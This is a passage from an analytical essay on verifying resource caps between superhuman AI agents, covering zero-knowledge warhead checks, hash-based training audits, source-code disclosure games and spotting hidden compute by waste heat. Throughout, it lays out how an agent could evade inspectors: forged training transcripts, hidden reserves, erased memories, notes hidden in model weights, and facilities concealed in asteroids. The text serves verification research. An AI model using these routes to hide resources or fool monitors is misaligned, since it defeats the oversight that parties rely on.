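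Both sides would probably attack the machines that hold the keys before attacking the mathematics. A one-time pad gives no protection against a seeker that has copied the pad or can read the message before the sender encrypts it.

### What encryption leaves in view

Encryption and steganography can hide messages but not a site's chips, power use or heat, and they protect small messages much better than large flows. A hidden site can receive an order to start work in a few dozen bits, but training a model across several sites takes far more data. At 2 gigabits a second, the low end of what Google DeepMind's four-region training run used, a link carries about 170 trillion bits a day, far too many to hide in noise. The hider would have to send them openly as encrypted traffic and give a false reason for the volume.

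The arithmetic behind the square-root law also helps a seeker detect anything that gives off a steady signal. Suppose a site adds heat equal to 1% of the normal random variation between measurements. If the measurements are independent, the seeker needs about (3 ÷ 0.01)² = 90,000 of them before the extra heat is three times the uncertainty in their average. At one measurement an hour, that takes about ten years.

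A sender can spread a short message more thinly over a longer period, but a data centre gives off heat every day. To stay equally well hidden as the number of measurements *n* grows, the data centre would have to keep its extra heat proportional to 1/√*n*. If its computing falls at the same rate, its total work grows only as √*n*, so watching it for a hundred times as long would allow it only ten times as much work.

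As with hidden messages, this holds only if the seeker knows the normal level. A seeker that doesn't know how much heat a particular factory should give off could average its measurements forever and never notice that a tenth of the heat came from hidden chips. Measurements from before the chips arrived would help. So would the factory's production records, if the hider had not falsified them.

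## Proofs of compliance, for warheads and for source code

Cryptography can help the seeker as well as the hider. Even an honest party may refuse an inspection that would expose its weapon designs or AI models. A zero-knowledge proof would remove that reason to refuse, because it reveals nothing except that a statement is true. Researchers have designed such checks for nuclear warheads and AI training. Some theorists also hope that AI agents could verify each other's intentions by reading each other's code.

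### Confirming a warhead without learning its design

Treaties between the United States and Russia have limited deployed nuclear weapons, which inspectors can count through the missiles, submarines and bombers that carry them. A treaty on stored warheads would need a way to confirm that a sealed container holds a real one. Otherwise a state could hand over dummies for dismantling and keep the warheads. But a radiation measurement detailed enough to detect a dummy would also reveal the design of a real warhead.

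The usual proposal is an information barrier, a device that takes the measurement, analyses it and shows the inspector only a green or red light. The host must be sure that the device leaks nothing, and the inspector must be sure that the host hasn't rigged it. Some systems also check very little. Glaser, Barak and Goldston's *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012) describes a project by the United States, Russia and the IAEA that confirmed only that an object contained at least a minimum amount of plutonium, with isotopes within set limits. A host that knows these limits can tell which fakes will pass.

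Their protocol would instead compare each object with a reference warhead, an idea they illustrate with marbles. Alice wants to prove to Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same large random number of marbles into both buckets of each pair. Bob chooses nine pairs to check. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the marbles in both. If each bag held 37 marbles and each bucket 5,214, he counts 5,251 twice. He learns that the bags match but not how many marbles they held. If Alice had rigged one pair to disguise unequal bags, there would have been only a one in ten chance that Bob left that pair unchecked.

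Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014), in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, applied the idea to neutrons. Their detectors contain tiny superheated droplets, and a fast neutron can turn a droplet into a visible bubble. There are no electronics to hack. A forerunner of the paper, *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier* (2013), gives the steps:

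1. The inspector picks a reference warhead at random from a site where the host keeps weapons ready for use. The host seals it and the objects to be tested in containers.
2. Both sides agree on a number, *N*<sub>max</sub>, which is how many bubbles a detector would show if nothing stood between it and the neutron source.
3. The inspector announces which orientations and detector positions to measure.
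4. The host knows the design, so it can work out how many bubbles a genuine warhead would produce at each position. In private, it preloads each detector with the difference between that number and *N*<sub>max</sub>.
5. The inspector chooses which preloaded detectors go behind the reference warhead and which go behind the test object.
6. Neutrons pass through both objects, and the inspector counts the bubbles.

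Suppose *N*<sub>max</sub> is 1,000 and a genuine warhead would produce 300 bubbles at some position. The host preloads 700, and the inspector counts about 1,000, which both sides knew in advance. If a fake lets more neutrons through and produces 400 bubbles, the total is about 1,100. The count typically varies by about √1,000, or 32, so the excess of 100 is about three times the typical random variation. The size of that variation depends only on the total, so it reveals nothing further about the warhead.

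A host with a fake warhead could preload a set of detectors to match it. But the host also needs a set that matches the reference warhead, and it doesn't know which set the inspector will use on which warhead. It guesses right half the time in each round, so its chance of passing five rounds is 1 in 32, or about 3%. A failed test also reveals part of the secret preload, so a host that cheats risks exposing its warhead design.

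### The laboratory test

In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016), Philippe, Goldston and colleagues tried the method on patterns of 5-centimetre aluminium and steel cubes under an aluminium hood. They placed seven bubble detectors behind each pattern and added up ten exposures, for an *N*<sub>max</sub> of 1,191.

| Object tested | Result |
|---|---|
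| Same pattern as the reference | Counts scattered around 1,191, as chance predicts |
| Pattern swapped from left to right | Clearly different |
| One steel cube added | Clearly different |
| One steel cube removed | Clearly different |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | Borderline: chance alone would produce such a result 1.3% of the time |

The test supports both halves of the claim, since the matching object revealed nothing and large changes were easy to detect. The borderline case shows that detecting small changes requires more bubbles or more rounds. Quadrupling the bubbles would halve the random variation relative to the total. But the objects contained no nuclear material, and the team used only one orientation and one neutron energy.

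Philippe and colleagues also calculated the odds for a larger inspection. Suppose a host presents one real reference warhead and nine fakes, with nine sets of detectors preloaded for the fakes. The inspector has a one in ten chance of matching every set to the right object by accident. If a mismatch goes unnoticed 10% of the time, the host escapes with a probability of

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19

A second round would lower that to about 4%. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) describes a later method that uses slower neutrons sensitive to isotopes as well as shape. But *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* (2023) concludes that nobody has fully worked out an optimal procedure.

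*Zero Knowledge Protocol* (2015), a review by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, describes a more basic weakness in the method, which shows only that the objects are alike. If the inspector has no independent reason to trust the reference warhead, it could be an empty container that every other object matches. The inspector must also keep track of the reference between visits. Taking the reference from a deployed missile helps, because a state that put dummies on its missiles would weaken its own defence.

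The Sandia group also worried about leaks. If the object is slightly out of line with the detectors, its edges show up in the counts, and a bias too small to notice in one test could become visible over many. A superhuman inspector would be good at extracting such traces. Glaser and Goldston (2015), in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, suggest a safeguard. Someone photographs the detectors but leaves the film undeveloped while the host privately checks the detectors for leaks. The inspector then reads the detectors and compares them with the photographs, which prove that the host changed nothing during the check.

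### Checking a declared training run

A data centre's owner faces a similar dilemma. It may be willing to prove that it has not trained a forbidden AI model, but not to show a rival its models, data or code. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a system based on hashes, which are short fingerprints of files. As long as the cryptography holds, nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash, so the owner can hand over a hash to commit itself to a file without revealing it.

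The system works as follows:

1. At random moments, built-in software on each chip copies the part of the AI model in its memory and stores a hash of the copy. The owner can't swap in an innocent model beforehand, because it doesn't know when the next copy is due.
2. The owner keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data, the settings and a series of saved versions of the model. It gives the inspectors only hashes of these.
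3. Inspectors select chips at random from a register, check them for tampering and read the stored hashes.
4. The owner has to match each hash to a transcript. On an isolated group of computers that both sides trust, a program repeats short stretches of the training and checks that each leads from one saved version to the next.
5. Another program checks the transcript against the agreed rules and reports only the result.

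The inspectors don't need to check every chip, because a large training run leaves traces on many of them. The table applies Shavit's formula to a stock of 10 million H100 chips that each record a hash about every ten days. If a run used at least twice the permitted computation, the inspectors want a 90% chance of catching it within 30 days of its end.

| Limit on a training run | Chips to inspect each year |
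|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> operations | about 760,000 |
| 10<sup>25</sup> operations | about 77,000 |
| 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations | about 6,000 |
| 1.3 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations | 58 |

If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, the limit of 10<sup>25</sup> would take 77 inspectors, compared with the IAEA's 280 in 2021. MIRI's draft treaty, with its limit of 10<sup>24</sup>, would need about 760.

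The largest gap is in the fourth step. An owner that has broken the rules knows the true transcript and may be willing to use more computing power to make a convincing false one than it used for the training. Other researchers have fooled an earlier version of this check. Shavit suggests making the owner commit to its data and settings before training starts, when it can't know which version of the model a chip will record. That doesn't work when a model generates its own training data by trial and error. Inspectors could also keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does.

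Repeating a computation exactly is difficult too. Chips round off their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order gives a slightly different total. *OVIG* (2026) describes exact repetition as difficult in training that developers have optimised for speed. It proposes a check that tolerates small differences, but any tolerance also lets a cheat make some small changes undetected.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, move much of the work to the trainer. Their software records a compact fingerprint of the model after every update and repeats a random sample of the updates. An undeclared change must either alter the fingerprint or affect so many weights that repetition is likely to expose it. On a model with 2 billion weights, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. But the fast version runs part of the check in a scrambled program on the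 trainer's own machines, and assumes that the trainer cannot forge or alter that program. This may catch a careless researcher, but a superhuman agent that controls the machine would be much harder to catch.

### What remains unbuilt

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that states could not verify rules for data centres today but could after five years of serious effort. It proposes a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. Each owner would reveal its data only to programs running there, and hashes would prove that the data had not changed. The hashes could come from security features already in some AI chips, or from new devices that record all traffic on a data centre's network.

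Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft published by MIRI, rejects the idea that rivals could both trust the same advanced chip. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing its chemical doping, which is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. In his design, simple devices hash all traffic into and out of a group of AI servers. Inspectors later pick hashes at random, and the owner supplies the original data to an isolated room inside its own data centre. At least three computers there, each trusted by a different party, repeat the work and release a verdict only if they agree. This is the more promising approach for two superhuman adversaries, because neither has to trust anything the other made.

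The chance of catching a false record grows with the number of random checks, just as the chance of finding a hidden stock grows with repeated independent searches. If 1% of the records are false, about 300 checks give a 95% chance of catching at least one, regardless of how many computers the owner has. If 0.1% are false, about 3,000 checks are needed. But 0.1% of 20 million H100-equivalents is 20,000, and inspectors would need about 60,000 checks to have the same chance of detecting hidden work equivalent to 1,000 chips.

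True zero-knowledge proofs would make the isolated room unnecessary, but they are slow. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove one pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). The chip could do the pass itself in under a second. This slowness may be acceptable if only a random sample of passes is checked, since 300 proofs would occupy one chip for less than three days. Proofs of training are less advanced, and the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes work that is only beginning to produce prototypes.

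Several other parts exist only as proposals or early experiments:

- a device with fixed circuits that removes hidden messages from network traffic
- cheap enclosures and power filters that stop data leaving by radio or through the power cables
- a zero-knowledge proof that reproduces a chip's exact rounding
- AI inspectors that judge what a computation was for and can't be tricked by instructions hidden in the data

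*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* likewise rates both training transcripts and a tamper-proof monitoring processor beside each AI chip as needing more research. Superhuman engineers could probably finish this work quickly, but they could also quickly find flaws in it.

### Programs that read each other

Proofs about past training don't show what an agent will do next, but the agent might prove what it will do by showing its source code. The idea comes from Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 work on program equilibrium, which DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) summarise in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*.

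Suppose two agents each decide once whether to keep to a cap. If both keep to it, each gets 3 points, and if both cheat, each gets 1. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Cheating is better for each agent whatever the other does, so both cheat and get 1 point. Tennenholtz has each agent submit a program that can read the other agent's program before it acts. Both could submit a program that keeps to the cap if the other program is identical to it and cheats otherwise. An agent that switched to a different program would face a cheating opponent and get at most 1 point instead of 3, so neither gains by switching.

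Cooperation of this kind is fragile, because two programs written to cooperate would both cheat if they differed by one character. A 2019 design by Caspar Oesterheld is based on behaviour instead. The program usually simulates the other program and copies its move, but it sometimes cooperates without running the simulation, so that two such programs don't simulate each other forever.

### Which copy is in charge?

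An agent could show its rival a cooperative program and let a different one run its factories and weapons. A hash can prove only that the program shown is the one the agent committed to earlier, so it can't rule out this deception. The reference warhead poses the same problem, since the comparison is useless if the reference isn't the same kind of object as those on the missiles.

One possible answer is trusted hardware, in which a chip holds a secret key and uses it to sign a statement about the program it is running. But Shavit notes that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat this protection, so inspectors would still have to examine chips for damage. Even an intact chip proves only what runs on it. To show that the program controls its factories and weapons, the agent could fit them with locks that only the program can operate, but this would prove nothing about any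 factory or weapon without a lock.

The agents could also build a successor together. Each would inspect every part and every line of code, and both would then hand over everything they own to it. Neither would have to wonder whether the code it was shown is the code that controls those resources, because the program both sides checked now controls them. Harack and colleagues describe a modest version of this, a neutral data centre. They suggest that rivals could jointly make simple monitoring chips in older factories, but consider joint production of the most advanced chips an unsolved problem.

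An agent can still secretly keep some of its resources. If two agents each own 100 units and one hides 5, the successor receives 195. The hidden reserve probably can't defeat the successor in an open fight, but it might be enough for a surprise attack. The honest agent has nothing left of its own, so it depends on the successor to find the reserve.

### Revealing secrets only to a safe counterpart

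Even agents that can prove things to each other may have good reasons not to. DiGiovanni and Clifton give the example of two countries disputing territory. The second has a strong army, but the first doubts this and makes a poor offer, so they fight. Inspectors could confirm the army's strength, but they would also learn which of two places is the second country's weak point.

Suppose the first country would gain 0.1 from a surprise attack on the weak point and lose 0.2 from an attack on the wrong place. If it has to guess, it expects to lose 0.05 and doesn't attack. After an inspection it would gain 0.1 for certain. The second country therefore refuses the inspection, and the two fight a war that both would rather avoid.

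DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is conditional disclosure, in which each side submits a program that reads the other's program and reveals its side's secrets only if the other program is committed to a fair settlement and won't exploit what it learns. They prove that such programs can sustain any outcome in which each player does at least as well as it would if the others punished it as harshly as they could, including those that no player could improve on without making another worse off. A zero-knowledge proof of the army's strength would also work, because it would keep the weak point secret.

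The result describes what ideal agents could achieve, and the authors say that current systems lack these abilities. It assumes that a player can withhold information but cannot reveal anything false, and that the programs really do control the players' actions. The model therefore assumes that the disclosed source code is the true copy. If a player's secrets include its resources, the model also assumes that full disclosure would reveal any hidden reserve.

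### Proving that nothing else exists

A party can prove that it has something by presenting it, but to prove that it has nothing else, it must account for all of a closed space whose size the inspectors know. This is possible for a single machine. If inspectors know how much a chip can calculate in a day and the owner accounts for all of it, the chip had no time for forbidden work. Inspectors can also fill a computer's memory with random data and ask for pieces of it back. If the computer returns every piece fast enough, its memory has no room for anything else.

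The same reasoning can cover a building if inspectors control every cable and door, but not a country, because nobody knows in advance how many machines or warheads it contains. Counting every chip from the factory onwards comes closest to covering a country, but it misses chips made before the count began or in a secret factory. In their slides on the warhead method, Glaser and Goldston list covert warheads outside the inspection system as very important, "but not discussed here". Harack and colleagues leave the detection of undeclared sites mainly to satellites and spies. Shavit notes that publishing training transcripts would not prove that a company had trained no other models.

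Proofs can still make the search easier by ruling out innocent sites. In the earlier example, a search of 20,000 sites produced 200 false alarms and nine real finds. If the owners of 19,000 innocent sites let inspectors in and proved what their machines did, about 10 false alarms would remain, and roughly half of all alarms would be real instead of 1 in 23. The seeker would also have good reason to look closely at anyone who refused a check that would reveal none of their secrets.

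### Reading an agent's memory

An agent that plans to use a hidden reserve has to keep some record of it. If its rival could read everything the agent knows, one inspection might reveal a reserve that years of satellite images had missed. The rival could also question the agent and watch its internal activity for signs of lying, since the *Rift* experiment suggests that lies can leave a recognisable trace there.

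Such an inspection need not expose everything. Cankaya describes a method called Agentic Witnessing, in which an AI auditor reads private files and can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Two agents could build an auditor together and have it answer only whether the inspected agent knows of any undeclared resources.

The record could be tiny, though. Locating a hidden site takes 49 bits, about a hundred-billionth of the data in a model with 671 billion weights. An encrypted note of that length could look like noise in the weights. Rounding the weights slightly differently might destroy the note, but the seeker would never learn its contents.

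The agent could also set up the reserve before the inspection, with its own copy of the program and instructions to make contact after some years, and then erase every trace of this from its own memory. The auditor would truthfully report that the agent knew of no reserve. But the agent would then be unable to direct the reserve, warn it of a search or include it in its plans.

Deliberate forgetting is harder to hide if the agent's memory has a reliable history. If monitoring devices had hashed its work since before it acquired the reserve, the agent would have to produce the original records of that period. They would show either the plan or a gap. The seeker would still need to know that the agent did all its thinking on monitored machines, because a single unmonitored one would be enough to plan a reserve.

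## Waste heat and hiding in space

An agent that can build beyond Earth has far more places to put an unmonitored machine. The solar system has sunlight, raw materials and an enormous empty volume, with no neighbours or customs records. But a machine in space has no seawater to carry its heat away, as an undersea data centre does. It can usually lose heat only by radiating it, and a distant telescope can detect that radiation.

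### Why computing gives off heat

The electricity that runs a chip or a motor turns into heat, which the machine has to shed as fast as new energy comes in. *Slysh haloes* (Garrett, 2026), a study of how cold computing centres around other stars would look from Earth, allows only two exceptions, which are storing the energy and sending it away in a tight beam. But storage fills up, and the owner can't use the energy it beams away for any more work.

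The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing information must produce heat however good the engineering is. Erasing a bit sets it to 0 whether it held a 0 or a 1. Two possible states become one, so the bit's entropy, a measure of disorder, falls by *k* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per kelvin). Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. At temperature *T*, that takes an amount of heat

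*E* = *kT* ln 2

At 300 K, roughly room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules per bit. At 3 K, just above the temperature of the background radiation that fills the universe, it is 2.9 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules, so the same energy can erase a hundred times as many bits. According to *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014), an experiment confirmed the principle in 2012.

Today's chips use far more energy than this bound requires. An H100-equivalent that draws one kilowatt and performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second uses 10<sup>−12</sup> joules per operation, enough to erase about 350 million bits at room temperature. An operation on 8-bit numbers probably needs to erase no more than a thousand bits. Superhuman engineers could therefore, in principle, cut the heat by a factor of several hundred thousand before reaching Landauer's bound.

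They might even go below the bound, because it applies only to erasing information. A reversible computer keeps enough information to run every step backwards. It works out an answer while saving all the intermediate results, copies the answer, and then retraces its steps until its memory returns to its original state. This takes extra memory and roughly twice as many steps.

Reversible circuits also take time, because they waste less energy the more slowly they switch. *Time, Space, and Energy in Reversible Computing* notes that the waste reaches zero only if the computation is infinitely slow. But during a slower step, more current leaks and more errors accumulate, and correcting errors means erasing them, which also wastes energy. Suppose a step that lasts a time *t* loses *a*/*t* to friction and *bt* to leaks and errors. The total loss is smallest when *t* = √(*a*/*b*), where it equals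 2√(*ab*). To cut that minimum to a tenth without changing *a*, engineers must make *b* a hundred times smaller, and each step then takes ten times as long. *Quantum Foundations of Classical Reversible Computing* (2021) derives the same scaling for a broad class of reversible circuits.

Reversible computing lets a hider give off less heat by running more machines more slowly. At a tenth of the speed, it would need ten times as many machines for the same output. So far the savings are modest. *Design of Reversible Computing Systems; Large Logic, Languages, and Circuits* (2023) cites simulations in which reversible circuits on an old type of chip used about a tenth of the usual energy. Some superconducting circuits at 4 K have given off less heat per operation than Landauer's bound, but a refrigerator in a room at 300 K needs at least 74 joules of work to remove each joule of heat from a circuit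 at 4 K.

### How far away a telescope can detect the heat

At a distance *d* from a source that radiates a power *P* evenly in all directions, the power reaching each square metre is

*F* = *P* ÷ (4π*d*<sup>2</sup>)

Suppose a facility near Jupiter's orbit uses 10 gigawatts, about ten times as much as Colossus 2, and radiates it at 300 K. Its distance from Earth is about 5 astronomical units (AU), where one AU is the distance from the Earth to the Sun, or 1.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> metres. The flux at Earth is

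*F* = 10<sup>10</sup> ÷ (4π × (7.5 × 10<sup>11</sup>)<sup>2</sup>) ≈ 1.4 × 10<sup>−15</sup> watts per square metre

WISE, a NASA satellite that mapped the whole sky in 2010, could detect infrared light as faint as 1 millijansky at a wavelength of 12 micrometres (Griffith, Wright and colleagues, 2015, *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III*). A millijansky is 10<sup>−29</sup> watts per square metre per hertz. A perfect radiator at 300 K emits about 2.9 × 10<sup>−14</sup> of its power in each hertz near that wavelength. The facility would therefore register at about 4 millijanskys, or four times WISE's limit.

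| Distance from the telescope | Smallest 300 K source WISE could detect | Roughly equal to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 AU | 0.1 GW | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
| 5 AU | 2.4 GW | 2.4 million H100-equivalents |
| 30 AU (Neptune's orbit) | 86 GW | 86 million H100-equivalents |
| 100 AU | 960 GW | A twentieth of humanity's power use |

These figures slightly overstate the seeker's ability to detect objects. WISE reached its sensitivity limits by combining several exposures, which works less well for an object that moves between them. But WISE's mirror was only 40 centimetres wide, and a superhuman seeker could build much larger telescopes.

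### Searches for the heat of other civilisations

The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested in 1960 that a civilisation using much of its star's light would be detectable by its waste heat. Astronomers call a swarm of structures that collects such light a Dyson sphere, and they have used WISE, an infrared space telescope, to look for Dyson spheres.

Griffith and colleagues searched about 100,000 galaxies for civilisations that had spread from star to star. They modelled each galaxy as old stars plus waste heat, so infrared light from ordinary dust counted as possible waste heat. Even so, no galaxy appeared to convert more than 85% of its starlight into waste heat, and only 50 appeared to convert more than half. Dust heated by new stars probably explains those 50, though the team had not checked each one rigorously. The survey could not rule out civilisations that used a smaller share of their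 galaxy's light, or whose heat fell mainly outside the wavelengths measured by the survey's satellite.

Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, looked at only 129 galaxies but modelled the stars, dust and central black hole of each one at 24 wavelengths. They measured their method's sensitivity by adding artificial waste heat to the data in 1,419 tests. In galaxies that form few stars, they could detect swarms capturing as little as 4–5% of the starlight. They found none, and concluded with 95% confidence that fewer than 2.6% of galaxies contain swarms capturing a quarter of the light. The limits cover only swarms warmer than about 100 K. Even 4% of the starlight in a large galaxy is the output of billions of stars.

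Project Hephaistos, based in Uppsala, searches for Dyson spheres around single stars in our own galaxy. In its second paper, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) combined data from WISE and two other surveys for about 5 million stars. Seven small red stars within 1,000 light years had unexplained infrared light that could have come from Dyson spheres capturing about 7% to 17% of each star's output. In the third paper, Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) found that the stars were otherwise ordinary, with no sign that they were young enough to be surrounded by dust from planet formation.

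The much sharper James Webb Space Telescope observed two of the seven in 2025. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in the project's fourth paper, report that the extra light comes from distant galaxies that appear about one arcsecond (1/3,600 of a degree) from each star. WISE blurs its images over 6 to 12 arcseconds, so it had merged each star with the galaxy behind it. Other astronomers have found radio emission near several of the candidates and small shifts in the position of the infrared light for most of them. Background galaxies may therefore explain all seven, but this is settled for only two.

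The 2024 paper considered this risk but underestimated it. It put the chance of a suitable galaxy lying close enough to a given star at about 1 in 80,000, and applied that to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at its longer wavelengths. That gives two or three accidental matches. But WISE may have detected some of those stars at these wavelengths only because a galaxy behind them added its light. Applying the same chance to all 5 million stars gives about 60 matches. Zackrisson and colleagues consider 60 too high, because the project's other tests would have rejected many of them. Even when a coincidence is this rare, a seeker examining millions of objects can find a handful of convincing false alarms.

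These searches show how much heat would escape notice, but not how well a civilisation can hide, because nobody knows whether there was anything to find. If swarms had caused the extra light from the two stars that Webb observed, they would have been using up to about 10<sup>24</sup> watts, some 50 billion times humanity's power use. *Stellar J-Harvesting* (2026) considers a civilisation that draws 10<sup>18</sup> watts from its star's rotation, and finds that its heat would be far too faint for WISE to detect at a typical distance of 3,000 light years. For two agents in one solar system, the table of distances above is the better guide.

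### Staying cold or looking natural

An agent could try to evade an infrared telescope by radiating at a lower temperature. This moves the same amount of heat to longer wavelengths, but it requires a much larger radiator because the heat radiated per square metre is proportional to the fourth power of the temperature. The table uses Garrett's figures for thin panels that radiate from both sides.

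| Temperature | Radiator area for 10 GW | Roughly the size of |
|---|---|---|
| 300 K | 11 km² | A large airport |
| 30 K | 110,000 km² | Bulgaria |
| 12 K | 4.2 million km² | The European Union |

WISE would miss the two colder radiators, but a telescope designed for longer wavelengths might detect them. Garrett calculates that existing surveys could reveal about 10<sup>20</sup> watts of cold waste heat around a star 33 light years away, although a single 10<sup>12</sup>-watt installation would be undetectable at twice that distance. Sunlight also limits where an agent can stay cold without refrigeration. It warms a dark object to about 125 K near Jupiter's orbit and 28 K at 100 AU.

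The agent could instead aim its heat away from the observer. A beam 11 degrees wide would miss most of the sky, but to fit all its heat into that beam, a radiator at the same temperature would need an opening with about 100 times the area of a plain radiator. A telescope inside the beam would also receive about 400 times as much heat as it would from a source that radiated evenly in all directions. Aiming works against an observer on one planet, but not against one whose telescopes are in places the agent doesn't know.

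Natural objects provide better cover. A dark asteroid 15 kilometres wide near Jupiter's orbit absorbs about 10 gigawatts of sunlight and radiates it as heat. If an agent put a 1-gigawatt facility inside and spread its heat evenly, the surface would warm by only about 3 K. To notice that, the seeker would need to know the asteroid's reflectivity very precisely or have measurements from before the facility was built. Around other stars, Garrett expects artificial radiators to have a smoother spectrum than dust. He concedes that engineers could design a surface to defeat that test, though the source's shape and motion could still reveal it.

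A cold body can also store heat. Suppose the agent ran pipes through an icy body 10 kilometres wide beyond Neptune, at about 40 K. The ice could absorb 10 gigawatts for more than 400 years before it neared melting, and heat takes thousands of years to reach the surface through a kilometre of ice. If the agent used energy at humanity's present rate, the ice would near melting in less than three months. Storage can therefore hide a modest facility for centuries, but a large energy user would need a constant supply of new bodies.

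A facility that runs more slowly produces less heat. Near Jupiter's orbit, one that used 2 gigawatts instead of 10 would stay just below WISE's detection limit, but would take five times as long to do the same work with the same chips. Dividing the work among several sites would also reduce the heat from each.

Small probes can be very hard to detect. A telescope as sensitive as WISE would have to be within about 15,000 kilometres of a 1-watt probe to detect its heat. A high-speed launch is much harder to hide. A 1-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light carries 4.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> joules, so a launcher that accelerated it in an hour would have to deliver 1.25 gigawatts. If the launcher wasted as much energy as it delivered, WISE could detect it from more than 3 AU away. Accelerating the same probe to 10 kilometres a second takes only about 14 kilowatt-hours, but the probe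 would then need 14 years to travel 30 AU.

### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, propose that advanced civilisations might be invisible because they are waiting for the universe to cool. Background radiation cools as the universe expands, and will approach a final temperature near 3 × 10<sup>−30</sup> K in about 1.4 trillion years. Landauer's bound on the energy needed to erase a bit falls in proportion, so a joule could then erase about 10<sup>30</sup> times as many bits as it can today. A patient civilisation would gather matter now, leave it almost unused, and compute later. It would give off hardly any heat while it waited, even with automated monitors guarding its territory.

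The proposal also assumes, among other things, that such civilisations arose long before ours, can keep their own members from starting early, and can defend what they hold. If it is right, a waiting civilisation should prevent the loss of matter it plans to use, for example when galaxies collide. Sandberg and colleagues take the absence of such engineering as evidence against some kinds of waiting civilisation, but not against those interested only in their own galaxy.

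Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that the gain from waiting depends on the unstated assumption that the entropy from erased bits must go into the background radiation. It can go into other matter instead. If a civilisation has a hot body and a cold one, an engine running between them can power the erasure and put the entropy into the cold body. This works until the two bodies reach the same temperature, and the number of bits it can erase doesn't depend on the temperature of the background radiation.

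Today's universe is full of matter at unequal temperatures. Bennett and colleagues conclude that a civilisation capable of reversible computing gains nothing by waiting if it has not yet taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up these temperature differences. Until then it has a reason to expand, even to take cold and apparently useless matter.

The reply shows that thermodynamics is a poor reason to leave a stock idle. But two agents under a cap already have another reason to do so, and the reply does not imply that an idle stock is any easier to find.

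### Filling the region with sensors

Large-scale energy use is therefore hard to hide in space, while an idle stock is easy to hide. Near Jupiter's orbit, WISE could detect a warm facility of 2.4 gigawatts. An idle object there radiates only the sunlight it absorbs, and would have to be about 15 kilometres wide for WISE to detect its heat. An asteroid of that size weighs around 3 trillion tonnes. Ordinary telescopes can find smaller objects by reflected sunlight, but these would look like any other rock.

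A superhuman seeker could spread telescopes as sensitive as WISE throughout the space inside Neptune's orbit, so that no point there was far from one.

| Greatest distance to a sensor | Sensors needed | Smallest 300 K source detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 AU | 40,000 | 100 MW |
| 0.1 AU | 40 million | 1 MW |
| 0.01 AU | 40 billion | 10 kW |

Reducing the detection threshold by a factor of 100 takes 1,000 times as many sensors, because the threshold is proportional to the square of the spacing between sensors, while the number of sensors is inversely proportional to its cube. Material would not be the obstacle, since 40 million sensors at one tonne each would weigh as much as one asteroid about 340 metres wide. With a threshold of 1 megawatt, the sensors in the middle row could detect a warm site of about 1,000 H100-equivalents anywhere in the region, which no present-day search could do.

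False alarms would limit even the densest network. A rock 15 metres wide near Jupiter's orbit gives off as much heat as a 10-kilowatt facility, and such rocks are extremely common. A warm facility would differ from the rocks in temperature, but one that radiated at 125 K or sat inside a larger rock might not. The seeker could send a probe to each suspicious object.

Idle stocks would be much harder to find even for this network, because no waste heat would distinguish the rocks that contained them. A probe orbiting a rock could calculate its density from its gravity and size, but the hider could leave enough empty space among its machines to match the density of stone, and the probe would then have to drill. The main asteroid belt contains more than a million bodies at least a kilometre wide, and even a rock 100 metres wide weighs about a million tonnes, large enough to contain a dangerous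 reserve. The network would have a better chance of detecting the agent while it hollowed out a rock or moved machines into it, provided the sensors were already in place.

The hider could also go farther out. A sphere with a radius of 3,000 AU has a million times the volume of one that reaches Neptune's orbit, so keeping a sensor within 1 AU of every point would take 40 billion sensors instead of 40,000. A signal from the edge would take 17 days to reach the Sun.

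Under a mutual cap, the other agent would want to inspect such a network too, because its forty million machines, spread across the solar system, could hide computers or weapons.

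## What each outcome means for checking a resource cap

A cap can hold even if the search for hidden stocks is imperfect. An agent will comply if it expects cheating to leave it worse off, so the detection probability the parties need depends on what a cheater could gain and lose.

### When cheating pays

Suppose an agent that keeps a secret reserve gains *G* if its rival misses the reserve and loses *L* if its rival finds it, both compared with keeping to the cap. If *p* is the chance of discovery, the agent's expected gain from cheating is

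(1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*

Cheating therefore pays when

*p* < *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*)

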